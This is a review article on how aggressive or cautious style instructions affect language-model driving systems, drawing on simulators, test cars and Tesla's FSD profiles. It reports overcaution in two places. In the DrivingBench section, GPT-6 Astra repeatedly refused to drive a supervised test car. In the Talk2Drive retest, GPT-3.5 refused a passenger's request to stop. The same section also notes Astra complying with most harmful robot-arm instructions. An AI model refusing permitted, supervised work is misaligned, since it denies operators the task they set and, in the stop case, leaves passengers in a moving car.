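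### Merging with another driver

In most of these simulations, the surrounding cars follow a fixed program. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov instead had two copies of the same LLM drive two cars that had to merge where two roads joined into one. Neither car had priority, and each could only accelerate or brake. The starting positions and speeds came from an earlier experiment with pairs of people, and the cars would collide if both held their speed.

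| Driver | Collisions | Average gap at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 3.9 m |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 9.3 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 3.8 m |

Each model drove 110 merges with the same prompt, which told it to avoid collisions, behave like a human, keep an appropriate distance and take no unnecessary risks. Gemini left almost exactly the same average gap as people but crashed nine times as often. The average excludes runs that ended in a collision, so Gemini's driving would have looked human in a style test that reported only typical gaps.

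The o3 cars were more cautious than people. Both cars changed speed substantially to make room in 94.5 per cent of o3 merges, compared with 53 per cent for human pairs. The o3 cars had no collisions in 110 runs, but their true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that their larger gaps made them safer than people.

Mohammad and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one at a time. Without the instruction to avoid collisions, o3's collision rate rose from 0 to 3.6 per cent and Gemini's from 25.5 to 30.9 per cent. Without the instruction to keep a distance and avoid risk, o3's rate was 0.9 per cent and Gemini's was 26.4 per cent. Chance alone could produce changes of this size. The paper describes 55 runs per variant, but some of these percentages are impossible with 55 runs and fit 110. Removing one cautious instruction may also have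 had less effect because the other stayed in the prompt.

These changes are much smaller than Jia and Li's jump from 51 to 98 per cent. Their sentence named an action that GPT-4o-mini could repeat, and repeating it solved the problem. "Take no risks" leaves the model to work out what a safe merge requires. If Gemini had trouble predicting the other car's movements, telling it to be more careful wouldn't have helped much.

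*Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* (Mooi, 2026), a master's thesis on the same task, documents how the prompt developed. In early tests, GPT-4.1 collided in 70 per cent of merges with a basic prompt and in 39 per cent when the prompt asked it to reason in steps. When a target speed was added to the basic prompt, it collided in 99 per cent. The cars' speed then typically differed from their starting speed by 0.02 m/s, so they held the target speed and drove into each other.

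Mooi still kept a target speed in the final prompt because without one the car would stop to stay safe. With that prompt, o3 had no collisions, so the instruction that led GPT-4.1 to crash almost every time did no visible harm with a stronger model and a fuller prompt. GPT-4.1 responded to a target speed much as GPT-4o-mini responded to "prefer SLOWER". Both models followed their instructions literally, and whether that was safe depended on the road.

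### How far the simulators limit these results

The five actions in highway-env cover only part of a driving style. An aggressive agent can ask for a higher speed or another lane, but it can't choose to brake late, steer sharply or hold a particular gap. The simulator's built-in controllers also prevent many mistakes. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares ways of letting AI agents control simulated vehicles. The no-collision score was 0.905 when agents chose high-level actions, 0.507 when they controlled the vehicle directly and 0.285 when they drew the path themselves. An instruction to drive aggressively could do more damage through direct control, so crash rates from highway-env shouldn't be applied to systems that allow it.

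With one decision per second, a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres between decisions and a car at 20 m/s travels 20. The faster car has fewer chances to correct a mistake before it reaches the vehicle ahead, so these tests probably exaggerate the danger of speed for any system that can react sooner. PADriver's simulation, by contrast, advances ten times a second, and the model apparently chooses an action at each step, but each choice takes 1.4 seconds to compute. A real car with the same computer would react much later than the simulated one, so the simulation probably understates how often PADriver's fast mode would crash.

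Jia and Li found that the decision rate can reverse a result. In small tests of 20 runs each, giving GPT-4o-mini a DiLu-style memory raised the share of collision-free runs by 40 percentage points at one decision every two seconds and by 16 at one per second, but lowered it by 30 at three per second. They didn't vary the rate for the cautious sentence, so the size of its effect is known only for a car that decides once a second.

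PADriver's main result is large enough to be credible despite the small number of runs. Subtler questions, such as whether a polite request for speed is safer than a blunt one, would need far more runs to answer.

The choice of model may be the most serious limitation. PADriver uses a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Jia and Li's main results come from GPT-4o-mini, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. When Jia and Li tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B on the merging road, it avoided a collision in at least 90 per cent of runs with every method they tried, even without memory. A cautious instruction could have improved safety only slightly there. An aggressive instruction might still cause harm, but none of these experiments tested one on a model that already drove well.

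## Style instructions in simulated city driving

In CARLA, a vision-language-action model plans a path and a speed from its camera image, so a style instruction can affect more of the driving than it can in highway-env, where the model chooses among five actions. It could change, for example, how hard the car brakes. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of giving such a model a style on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. All four systems drove faster under an aggressive instruction than under a conservative one, but only one system's success rate fell by more than about a percentage point.

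### Four ways to give a model a style

The simplest way to request a driving style is to name it in the prompt. The researchers did this with SimLingo, a model of about a billion parameters that drives from a front camera. SimLingo learned a single way of driving, so it has no aggressive or conservative examples to draw on when the prompt names one of those styles.

Another way is to train on labelled driving. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) added style labels to nearly 30,000 existing clips of real driving from Singapore and the United States. A set of rules classified each clip using measurements such as speed and distance to other vehicles, and a vision-language model classified it from the video. A clip was labelled aggressive if either method classified it that way, but conservative only if both methods agreed. The driving model then receives the label as an extra input.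 StyleDrive's benchmark uses traffic that can't react, so the closed-loop results below come from a similar system that other researchers built for comparison.

Style labels added after a drive is recorded can reflect the traffic rather than the driver. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median speed in StyleDrive's "conservative" clips was 0.45 m/s, and that the car was moving at less than 2 m/s in 77.5 per cent of them. A car waiting in a queue looks cautious whoever is driving it, so a model trained on these clips may learn to associate "conservative" with stopped traffic. This problem may not affect the comparison system, which uses StyleDrive's method of inputting labels but not necessarily its clips.

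Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, used reinforcement learning to adjust SimLingo's speed and steering. The reward has three parts:

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The efficiency score is exp(−α × |speed − preferred speed|), which is highest at the preferred speed. GPT-5 proposed the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and situation, within upper limits fixed for each style, and experts then revised its proposals. An aggressive instruction raises the efficiency weight and the preferred speed, and lowers the time-to-collision threshold.

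A car can therefore use up the extra margin without losing any reward. The language model and the experts decided before training how much safety an aggressive driver may give up, so Drive My Way's results partly measure their judgement. Each of 20 situations has nine instructions, three per style at different levels of directness, and urgency cues such as "I'm in a hurry" count as aggressive instructions.

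PersonaDrive gives its driving model examples of human driving in the requested style, never a style label. Fifteen people drove CARLA routes on a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, repeating each route under three instructions. The researchers stored the recorded moments in one database per style. As the car drives, software searches the requested style's database for the two moments most like the present one, comparing the camera image, speed, pedals, steering and navigation command. The model receives both examples, including the path each person took over the next 2.5 seconds, and then plans its own. Changing the style only requires searching a different database.

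### Speed rises more clearly than failures

The table shows how each system changed between the conservative and the aggressive instruction.

| System | Average speed (m/s) | Change in speed | Success rate | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, style named in prompt | 7.21 → 7.66 | +6% | 65.6 → 65.8% | 78.2 → 78.6 |
| StyleDrive-like system | 6.82 → 7.23 | +6% | 62.0 → 60.9% | 77.0 → 75.7 |
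| Drive My Way | 6.18 → 7.72 | +25% | 71.6 → 67.4% | 82.7 → 79.5 |
| PersonaDrive | 5.05 → 6.05 | +20% | 73.6 → 72.6% | 89.6 → 88.7 |

SimLingo's success rate and most of its driving behaviour stayed about the same. The model hardly drove aggressively, so this result provides little evidence about whether aggressive driving is safe.

Drive My Way's fall of 4.2 points, or about nine routes out of 220, is the only one large enough to suggest that a style instruction lowers the success rate. SimLingo's success rate without a style varied by about 2.1 points between runs. If that figure is a standard deviation and Drive My Way varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a gap of 4.2 points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. PersonaDrive's success rate was 73.6 per cent under the conservative instruction, 69.5 under the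 neutral one and 72.6 under the aggressive one. The 4.1-point drop from conservative to neutral is almost as large as Drive My Way's fall, and it is more plausibly due to chance than a sign that neutral driving is the most dangerous.

Smaller tests of Drive My Way give more reason to think that the aggressive instruction lowers the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues had the model imitate four individual drivers and compared its driving with and without a style instruction. In emergency-braking situations, the aggressive instruction lowered the score for all four drivers. In merging and traffic-sign situations, the conservative instruction raised it in seven of eight cases. Eleven of the twelve changes went in the expected direction, but they aren't independent, because they all come from one model and only three routes per situation.

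The largest fall in average score, from 95.1 to 84.0, was for the imitation that was already the fastest of the four in those situations. Its average speed rose from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s. This fits the argument that extra speed matters most when the margin is already small, but a single event could also explain the fall. With three routes, one more red-light violation would lower the average score by about 10 points, and one more collision with a vehicle would lower it by at least 13.

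A control version of Drive My Way makes it harder to attribute failures under the aggressive instruction to speed alone. Wang and colleagues fixed the three reward weights and let the instruction change only the safety and comfort thresholds. Under the aggressive instruction, this version was slightly faster than the full system, averaging 7.86 m/s, and failed less often, succeeding on 71.0 per cent of routes. Under the conservative instruction, it was 25 per cent faster than the full system, and its success rate was only half a percentage point lower. The full system's slower driving therefore brought very little safety benefit measurable on this benchmark, and it lengthened the average journey from 23 seconds to 47.

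The choice of system affected success rates more than the style did. PersonaDrive's success rate when driving aggressively was 7 percentage points higher than SimLingo's when driving conservatively. Most of that lead seems to come from general driving skill. In a test without styles, PersonaDrive achieved a success rate of 72.3 per cent by retrieving examples of a rule-based expert's driving, compared with 67.3 per cent for SimLingo. Training SimLingo further on the same routes, without retrieval, gave 66.4 per cent.

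The Driving Scores are less reliable than the success rates for comparing systems. Wang and colleagues end a route at the first collision, which lowers the share of the route completed but can't change the success rate, because a route with a collision has already failed. SimLingo's Driving Score was about 78 under this rule, compared with 85 in the standard test, while its success rate hardly differed. Srewa and colleagues report following the same procedure, yet PersonaDrive's score was about 89 in both tests. If PersonaDrive's routes continued after collisions, its Driving Score overstates its lead.

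### Why the cost looks smaller than on the highway

PADriver's fast mode failed 13 of 30 highway runs and its slow mode failed one. The CARLA results show no difference nearly that large, partly because the speeds are lower. With the reaction time and braking used in the first stopping example, a car following another at the same speed v, in m/s, needs a gap of v + v²/48 metres. Drive My Way's increase from 6.18 to 7.72 m/s raises this gap from 7 to 9 metres. Switching PADriver from slow to fast mode raises its speed from 66 to 87 km/h and the gap from 25 to 36 metres.

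Drive My Way also kept well back from the vehicle ahead. Its average gap was 30 metres under the conservative instruction and 26 metres under the aggressive one, and even the shorter gap was about three times what it needed. A few gaps may have been very short, but the car was clearly not tailgating for most of the drive.

The instructions also differed. PADriver's fast prompt told the model to avoid slowing down, whereas Drive My Way kept a safety term in its reward under every style. PersonaDrive's model learned aggressive driving from examples by people who were told to go as fast as they could "without crashing", stay close behind other cars and cut in front of drivers who were trying to merge. Srewa and colleagues report how fast these people drove but not how often they crashed.

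Bench2Drive routes are also only about 150 metres long, with one staged situation each, so a driver who accepts slightly more risk at every lane change has few chances to show it. By comparison, a full run in PADriver's fast mode covers over 700 metres.

The success rate can also hide a change in the kind of failure, because it treats late arrivals and crashes alike. A conservative car may fail by waiting too long behind an obstacle, and an aggressive one by hitting something. If crashes replace late arrivals, the driving becomes more dangerous but the success rate stays the same. Neither team breaks down the failures by style, so the published results don't show whether this happened.

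Ordinary mistakes also make it hard to detect a few extra crashes caused by haste. Even the most successful system failed about a quarter of the routes under its conservative instruction. Srewa and colleagues describe a junction where SimLingo consistently turns right through a red light, which looks like a lack of skill and would fail the route under any style. Because such failures are common, the CARLA tests don't establish that aggressive driving is harmless in a city, only that these particular instructions, given to these models, produced at most a modest rise in recorded failures.

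### Fifteen people and the model that copied them

Traffic might also limit how much style a city driver can express. Zheng and colleagues compared 16 drivers, most of them driving systems, in the same recorded scenes. The driver's identity explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in average speed, but 29 per cent of the variation in peak braking and 46 per cent of the variation in sideways jerk. They conclude that the road and the traffic determine average speed, while style appears in how a driver accelerates, brakes and steers.

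People in PersonaDrive's simulator changed their speed far more than Zheng and colleagues' results suggest. Over the same routes, they averaged 9.8 mph on their conservative drives and 17.5 mph on their aggressive drives, a rise of 79 per cent. Their neutral drives fell in between, at 13.2 mph. The two studies probably differ because of how they were designed. Zheng and colleagues used an open-loop test in which every plan starts at the recorded speed and lasts only a few seconds, so average speeds have little time to diverge. Also, nobody had asked their drivers to adopt different styles.

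The conservative instruction set a target of 10 to 15 mph on ordinary streets, so part of the difference between the conservative and aggressive human drivers comes from people following a stated speed. The aggressive drivers were also stationary for a larger share of the time, 20 per cent compared with 15, which shows that waiting at junctions cancelled some of the time they saved by driving faster between them. They did not necessarily stop more often, because a wait at a red light takes up a larger share of a shorter journey.

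PersonaDrive reproduced the order of the three styles by average speed, but with smaller differences between them. Human drivers averaged 4.4, 5.9 and 7.8 m/s, while the model averaged 5.1, 5.5 and 6.1 m/s. The gap between the slowest and fastest styles was 3.4 m/s for the humans and 1.0 m/s for the model, though the comparison is rough because the routes were different.

The retrieval method may be partly responsible. It searches for moments when a person was travelling at a similar speed, so when the car is moving slowly, it tends to retrieve moments when aggressive drivers were also moving slowly. Those examples may still show harder acceleration over the next few seconds, but not that an aggressive driver would already have been going much faster. Srewa and colleagues also mixed unstyled driving into the training to preserve basic skills, which could pull all three styles towards the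 middle.

Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty keeping styles apart in *StyleVLA*. They generated training examples with a conventional planner and removed those that didn't clearly show the intended style, noting that sporty and comfortable driving can be identical in dense traffic. In the remaining examples, sporty and comfortable driving still had similar average speeds (7.32 and 7.21 m/s), while safe driving averaged 6.39 m/s. They scored their model on how closely it matched the planner's path and didn't report crashes by style.

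### The same label on different cars

On its aggressive setting, PersonaDrive drove at 6.05 m/s, slower than every other system in the table on its conservative setting. It was 16 per cent slower than SimLingo and 11 per cent slower than the StyleDrive-like system. It was only 2 per cent slower than Drive My Way, a difference too small to matter, especially if the two teams handled collisions differently.

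The label therefore ranks the settings of one system but doesn't fix a level of risk. A passenger can infer from "conservative" that this car will drive more gently than it otherwise would, but a regulator who required every car to offer a conservative mode would learn very little about how any of them drives.

Average speed doesn't measure risk either. PersonaDrive was much slower on average under its conservative instruction than SimLingo was under its aggressive one, yet it scored higher for Efficiency (258 against 248). Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, so PersonaDrive may have driven briskly between long stops, or the traffic around it may have been slower. Acceleration might help to show which explanation is right, but the reported figures may not be comparable. PersonaDrive's figure under its aggressive instruction, 3.96 m/s², is well below every rival's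 under a conservative one. Some rivals' figures exceed 5 m/s², which is too high for a simple average over a whole drive, and the teams may have calculated them differently.

### What the comfort score measures

All four systems scored lower for comfort under the aggressive instruction, but this doesn't necessarily mean the ride was rougher. As described earlier, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the comfort score mostly tracks how long a car stands still. The benchmark divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those in which the car's motion stays within certain limits. Coding errors, such as comparing degrees with limits set in radians, make almost every second of movement fail, while a stationary car always passes.

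The researchers' corrected score divides the route into 100 equal distances, so a car gains no points while standing still. Across eight models, the score had almost no correlation with stationary time (0.06). SimLingo, which was stationary for 32 per cent of the time, fell from third place on the original score to last on the corrected one. The apparent conflict between comfort and good driving also disappeared when the researchers compared models at matched speed. The same check would be useful for comparing driving styles.

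Nobody has published corrected comfort scores for the styled systems, but the existing figures look suspicious. From conservative to aggressive, SimLingo's comfort score fell by 31 per cent, although its acceleration rose by only 2 per cent. PersonaDrive's comfort score fell by 16 per cent, while its acceleration rose by 25 per cent. If the score measured smoothness, it should have fallen more for PersonaDrive. A likelier explanation is that the aggressive cars spent less time standing still.

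Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the benchmark's default controller replaces a model's steering. This fault is less of a concern here because it did not affect SimLingo, and PersonaDrive uses SimLingo's controllers.

### What viewers thought of the styles

Wang and colleagues also had ten people compare recordings of individual drivers with Drive My Way's imitations of them and rate the resemblance from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers whose data the researchers had used to adapt the model, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two others. A competing method received between 3.5 and 6.2 for the same four drivers. The ratings suggest that the raters saw a resemblance, but they don't measure safety, since a faithful imitation of a dangerous driver would score just as well.

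Five other raters watched short clips of each system under each style instruction and scored them from 0 to 10. Drive My Way averaged 8.3 for both conservative and aggressive clips, while SimLingo averaged 6.8 and 6.9. SimLingo drove almost the same way under both instructions, so its scores are surprisingly high and suggest that people are generous when they know what a clip is supposed to show.

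The individual scores also reflect the raters' tastes. Two of the five raters scored the conservative clips higher than the aggressive ones for every system in every situation, and the other three always scored the aggressive clips higher. Each score combined how well the car followed the instruction with its efficiency, comfort and perceived safety, so a rater who dislikes fast driving would mark down an aggressive clip even if the car did exactly as asked. The ratings are reasonable evidence that viewers preferred Drive My Way's driving, but poor evidence about its safety.

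### When the other drivers are aggressive

Each styled system drove as a single car among ordinary simulated traffic, so the tests leave out much of the harm that an aggressive driver can do to others. On one route, PersonaDrive came up behind a cyclist. Under the conservative instruction, it followed at 1 to 3 m/s until the lane ahead was clear. Under the aggressive instruction, it immediately moved into the oncoming lane and passed the cyclist at almost 19 m/s (68 km/h). Bench2Drive does not penalise frightening a cyclist, and a car that overtakes like this without hitting anyone can still count as successful.

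In *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the harm to others by changing the surrounding traffic instead. In their system, HDSim, a language model describes a driver's character and writes code that distorts what that driver sees. For example, an aggressive driver may see the vehicles ahead as farther away than they are. An ordinary driving model then acts on the distorted view.

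InterFuser, an established driving system that had scored a perfect 100 in normal traffic, was tested on the road with 30 such drivers. Its Driving Score fell by 54.5 per cent among aggressive drivers and by 21.9 per cent among cautious ones. InterFuser still completed every route, so penalties accounted for the whole loss. For comparison, hitting one vehicle on every route would have lowered its score by 40 per cent. In the same aggressive traffic, five other driving systems lost between 22 and 68 per cent of their scores.

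The aggressive drivers themselves did much better. When Li and colleagues tested one in normal traffic, it scored 12 points below the normal driver's 91.2, while a cautious driver scored 3.2 points below. A test with only one aggressive car would therefore have missed most of the danger that arises when many cars drive that way. This agrees with simulations by Hang and colleagues, in which one aggressive car among patient ones caused little trouble, but two together came close to a collision.

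The loss among cautious drivers is harder to explain. Hesitant cars may cause problems for those around them, or InterFuser may have coped badly with any unfamiliar traffic. HDSim's aggressive drivers are also a poor match for a model told to hurry. They take risks because they misjudge distances, whereas PersonaDrive's aggressive examples came from people who could see the road correctly and were trying not to crash. A street full of PersonaDrive agents might be much safer than one full of HDSim's drivers. Srewa and colleagues plan to test several styled agents together, with a human driver among them.

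## Spoken requests and style modes in real cars

In a real test car, a person in the driver's seat brakes or steers before a bad decision causes an accident. Researchers therefore count takeovers, the times when that person takes control, instead of crashes. The person may take over for any reason from imminent danger to mild impatience.

### Talk2Drive and its drivers

Talk2Drive uses GPT-4 to turn a passenger's spoken requests into a target speed and steering settings. Cui and colleagues tested it in a 2019 Lexus RX450h on a three-lane highway and at an intersection at an Indiana proving ground, and in a stadium car park. Software transcribed each request and sent it to GPT-4 with the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather and the traffic. The prompt also contained worked examples, including one that gave "You drive too aggressively" as a reason to slow down.

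The researchers don't state how many people took part. Women made up 28.6 per cent of the drivers, which is two-sevenths, so there may have been only seven. (The figure for men is 61.4 per cent, which leaves a tenth of the group unaccounted for and is probably a misprint for 71.4.)

Drivers used either Talk2Drive or a simpler system that reacts to keywords such as "accelerate", without knowing which. The table gives the takeover rate with the keyword system first, then the rate with Talk2Drive.

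| Scenario | Direct request | Strong hint | Mild hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.20 | 0.77 → 0.31 |
| Intersection | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.21 |
| Car park | 0.07 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.67 → 0.24 |

"You are driving too conservatively" is a strong hint, and a remark about being late for work is a mild one. The keyword system is a weak baseline here, because a passenger who only mentions being late uses none of its keywords.

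Drivers took over when they found the car's behaviour unsatisfactory. Someone in a hurry might take over from a safe but slow car, but not from a fast one. The lower takeover rates are good evidence that GPT-4 understood what people wanted, but they don't measure safety.

Time to collision is more informative. Cui and colleagues compared Talk2Drive's time to collision with the average for human drivers performing the same manoeuvre. When it followed another car, Talk2Drive's was between 6.5 and 7.8 seconds, depending on how directly the passenger phrased the request, compared with 4.0 for people. The range was 1.9 to 3.1 seconds when it overtook, compared with 3.3, and 0.9 to 1.0 seconds when it went through the intersection without yielding, compared with 1.1. The car therefore kept a larger margin than people when following, but a smaller one in the two more assertive manoeuvres.

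The intersection result is the most worrying because it falls below the 1.5-second threshold that Cui and colleagues use for real cars. The safety driver might not have been able to prevent a collision if the other vehicle had acted unexpectedly.

Their overall driving score is nevertheless higher for these runs than for human driving, at about 60 compared with 56. A time to collision below the threshold earns zero points whether it is 1.1 seconds or 0.9, so the car lost no points by coming closer and gained some for a smoother ride. They also sort the results by manoeuvre and by how direct the request was, but do not separately compare requests for fast and gentle driving.

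### A model inside the car

Cui and colleagues later built a system around a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run in the car without a mobile connection. The model receives a camera image and the spoken request, and returns six numbers. Three determine how strongly the car corrects a difference between its actual and intended speed, and the other three determine how it balances accurate steering against gentle steering. Another part of the software sets the intended speed, so an aggressive request can make the car reach that speed more quickly but can't raise the intended speed itself.

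The team tested three manoeuvres: accelerating to 50 km/h behind another car, overtaking at 50 km/h, and turning at 30 km/h. The smaller model responded in 1.6 to 2.0 seconds, compared with about 5 to 6 seconds for GPT-4o. But it was less sensitive to the weather. It scored 72 for choosing gentler lane-change settings in bad conditions, compared with 89 for GPT-4o.

During lane changes, the average time to collision was 2.15 seconds with the onboard model and 2.44 with the default settings. Each average covers ten different commands, so the comparison doesn't show whether aggressive requests caused the decrease.

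Each driver gave at least five instructions per manoeuvre and made each trip twice, once with the default settings and once with the model. The published percentages fit 105 pairs of trips, with 24 takeovers under the default settings and 7 with the model. If there were 105 pairs, at most seven people took part.

Three drivers also tested a memory that stores a person's past requests and feedback. It reduced the takeover rate from 24 to 7 per cent. With the default settings, the same drivers took over on 44 per cent of trips, nearly twice the rate in the main test. With so few drivers, the results depend heavily on who took part.

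In both systems, a safety filter blocked values outside preset ranges, and a person was always ready to take over. These precautions are necessary, but they make it impossible to measure a crash rate, because the safety driver prevents many of the crashes that researchers would need to count. The distances driven are also far too short to estimate one. If a car drives *n* kilometres without a crash, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per kilometre (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A hundred kilometres without a crash is therefore compatible with one crash every 33 kilometres.

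### The same software with newer models

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover ran Talk2Drive's published software without a car. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four language models. The software transcribed each command, and the model chose one of several prepared scripts for actions such as changing lanes, adjusting speed or stopping.

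Newer models weren't faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, GPT-5.2 took 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, once took 105 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers more than 3 kilometres in that time. A passenger who had asked it to slow down would probably have repeated the request or panicked before it responded.

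Speech recognition accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of the average delay, but *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports about 0.17 seconds for this step in real-car experiments.

Transcription errors could also reverse the meaning of a style request. In one run, the software transcribed the complaint "You drive too aggressively" as "drive too aggressively", which reads like an order. The model correctly chose the script for adjusting speed, but the script's name doesn't indicate whether the car would have slowed down or sped up. In another run, the software transcribed "Slow down and move to the right lane" as an empty string, and Claude chose a lane change to the left.

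When told "Please speed up", all four models chose a lane change to the left. A simple keyword rule that came with Talk2Drive made the same choice, so the cause may be how the software sets up the highway scenario. A passenger who wanted a little more speed would have got an overtaking manoeuvre, which carries different risks.

GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Refusing this request means the car keeps moving. Feakins and colleagues point out that such a small test can show these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur on the road.

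### General-purpose models in a Toyota Corolla

In the systems described so far, conventional software did the driving and a language model adjusted it. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla themselves. An aftermarket kit gave each model pictures from a forward-facing camera and carried out its commands, which specified a direction, an amount of steering, a speed and a duration. The car kept moving while the model generated its next command, but braked if the previous one expired first.

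The course was a 127-metre corridor of cones in an empty car park, and each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra got 49 per cent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9, 10 and then 45 per cent. Grok 4.6 never got past 11 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 6 per cent every time. The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking. The eleven attempts covered about 430 metres, an average of one intervention every 43 metres.

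Ramabadran and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, with the advice that in turns it is "better to be aggressive" than to run out of room. They didn't compare it with a cautious prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a style instruction. It does show that aggressive steering can be a good idea even when aggressive speed is not.

Claude's best attempt failed because the car turned too gently. At a right-hand bend, Claude requested 30 per cent steering at 1.2 metres per second, and the car ran out of room. Even at the steering angles the car typically reached, its turning radius was about 16 metres.

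GPT-6 Astra's first attempt failed at the same bend, but for a different reason. It sped up before the turn and requested full steering too late. After a standard prompt to reflect on its mistakes, it chose to drive more slowly. On its second attempt, it requested speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 on the first, and checked the camera 33 times instead of 13. It also had more experience of the course by then, so the slower speed may not have been the main reason it succeeded.

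Hesitation also caused problems. In its second attempt, Claude kept the car moving only 15 per cent of the time and once acted on a picture that was 55 seconds old. Stopping to think made the next turn harder because the steering doesn't respond until the car is rolling. A steering change took about 4 seconds from a standstill and 1.9 seconds on the move.

The car's actual speed is poor evidence of how risky a model's commands were. GPT-5.6 Sol once commanded 1 metre per second, but the Toyota's own controller overshot and the car reached 2.8. A researcher who saw only the speed trace might conclude that Sol had commanded a reckless speed.

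During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to control a real car, while GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra was more likely to refuse when the instructions and tools emphasized the physical stakes more, and assurances about the safety driver didn't help. Sometimes it agreed to start, then refused when the operator told it to go. After the team changed the wording and the tools, every model drove in every recorded attempt.

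This reluctance doesn't seem to reflect a stable preference for caution. Ramabadran and colleagues cite a test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. A model may also refuse to drive in one setting and then drive too fast for a bend in another, so whether it agrees to drive is weak evidence of its driving style.

### Tesla's five speed profiles

Far more people have used style settings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, than in any of these experiments. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The driver chooses a preset speed profile on the touchscreen or with a scroll button on the steering wheel, so the car doesn't have to interpret a sentence. The profiles still raise many of the same questions about what a style label means.

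Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, describes the profiles as follows:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, few lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

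Only Sloth's description uses a fixed reference point, the speed limit. Tesla changed "under" the limit to "at or below" it in a later edition. The other descriptions compare a profile with traffic or with another profile, so a driver can't tell from them how fast Mad Max will go. They also don't mention following distance.

Tesla drivers used to have more direct control over speed. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* listed three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, and a separate setting for the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. An update in autumn 2025 made the scroll button change the profile instead of setting an exact speed offset. According to Tessie's copy of the release notes, *Version 2025.32.8.20*, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed."

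*特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes complaints from some owners who want the profile to control the car's driving style but want to set the speed themselves. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called a maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern" and indicated that the company had no plans to bring it back. Tesla instead wants FSD to learn what each driver prefers.

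According to the same report, the profiles can also change considerably from one software update to the next. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. In the CARLA tests, one system's aggressive setting was slower than another's conservative setting, but here the meaning of a label can change within the same car, even if the driver keeps the same setting.

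The default profile was Standard in the earlier manual, but by January 2026 new owners started with Sloth, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). Once a driver selects another profile, the car uses it again on the next drive. Someone who chooses Mad Max because they are late for a flight will therefore still have it on later trips unless they change it. If the driver instead tells the car they are late, the system has a reason to treat the request as temporary.

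### What officials have asked

In October 2025, soon after Mad Max's release, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, contacted Tesla for more information about the mode, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Some drivers had reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The agency also stressed that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. But a driver whom police in Colorado had caught speeding blamed FSD, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

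Earlier that month, NHTSA (2025) had opened a wider investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of the reports, the car ran a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Some cars appeared to stop completely at a red light and then drive through it. That looks more like a failure to recognize the signal than a risk taken to go faster, so a gentler profile might not prevent it.

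In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla eleven requests for information. The agency asked about software versions, warnings to the driver and the car's speed when it first gave an alert, but not about which speed profile was active. The vehicle logs it requested might contain that information. Tesla later obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for parts of its answer because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). The investigation was still open in March, when Electrek counted it as one of three concurrent federal investigations into FSD. The other two concerned driving in poor visibility and Tesla's reporting of crashes.

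The outcome of the questions about Mad Max is unclear. Speed profiles appear in neither the document that opened the traffic-violation investigation nor the December letter, so the case contains no official finding on whether an aggressive profile is less safe.

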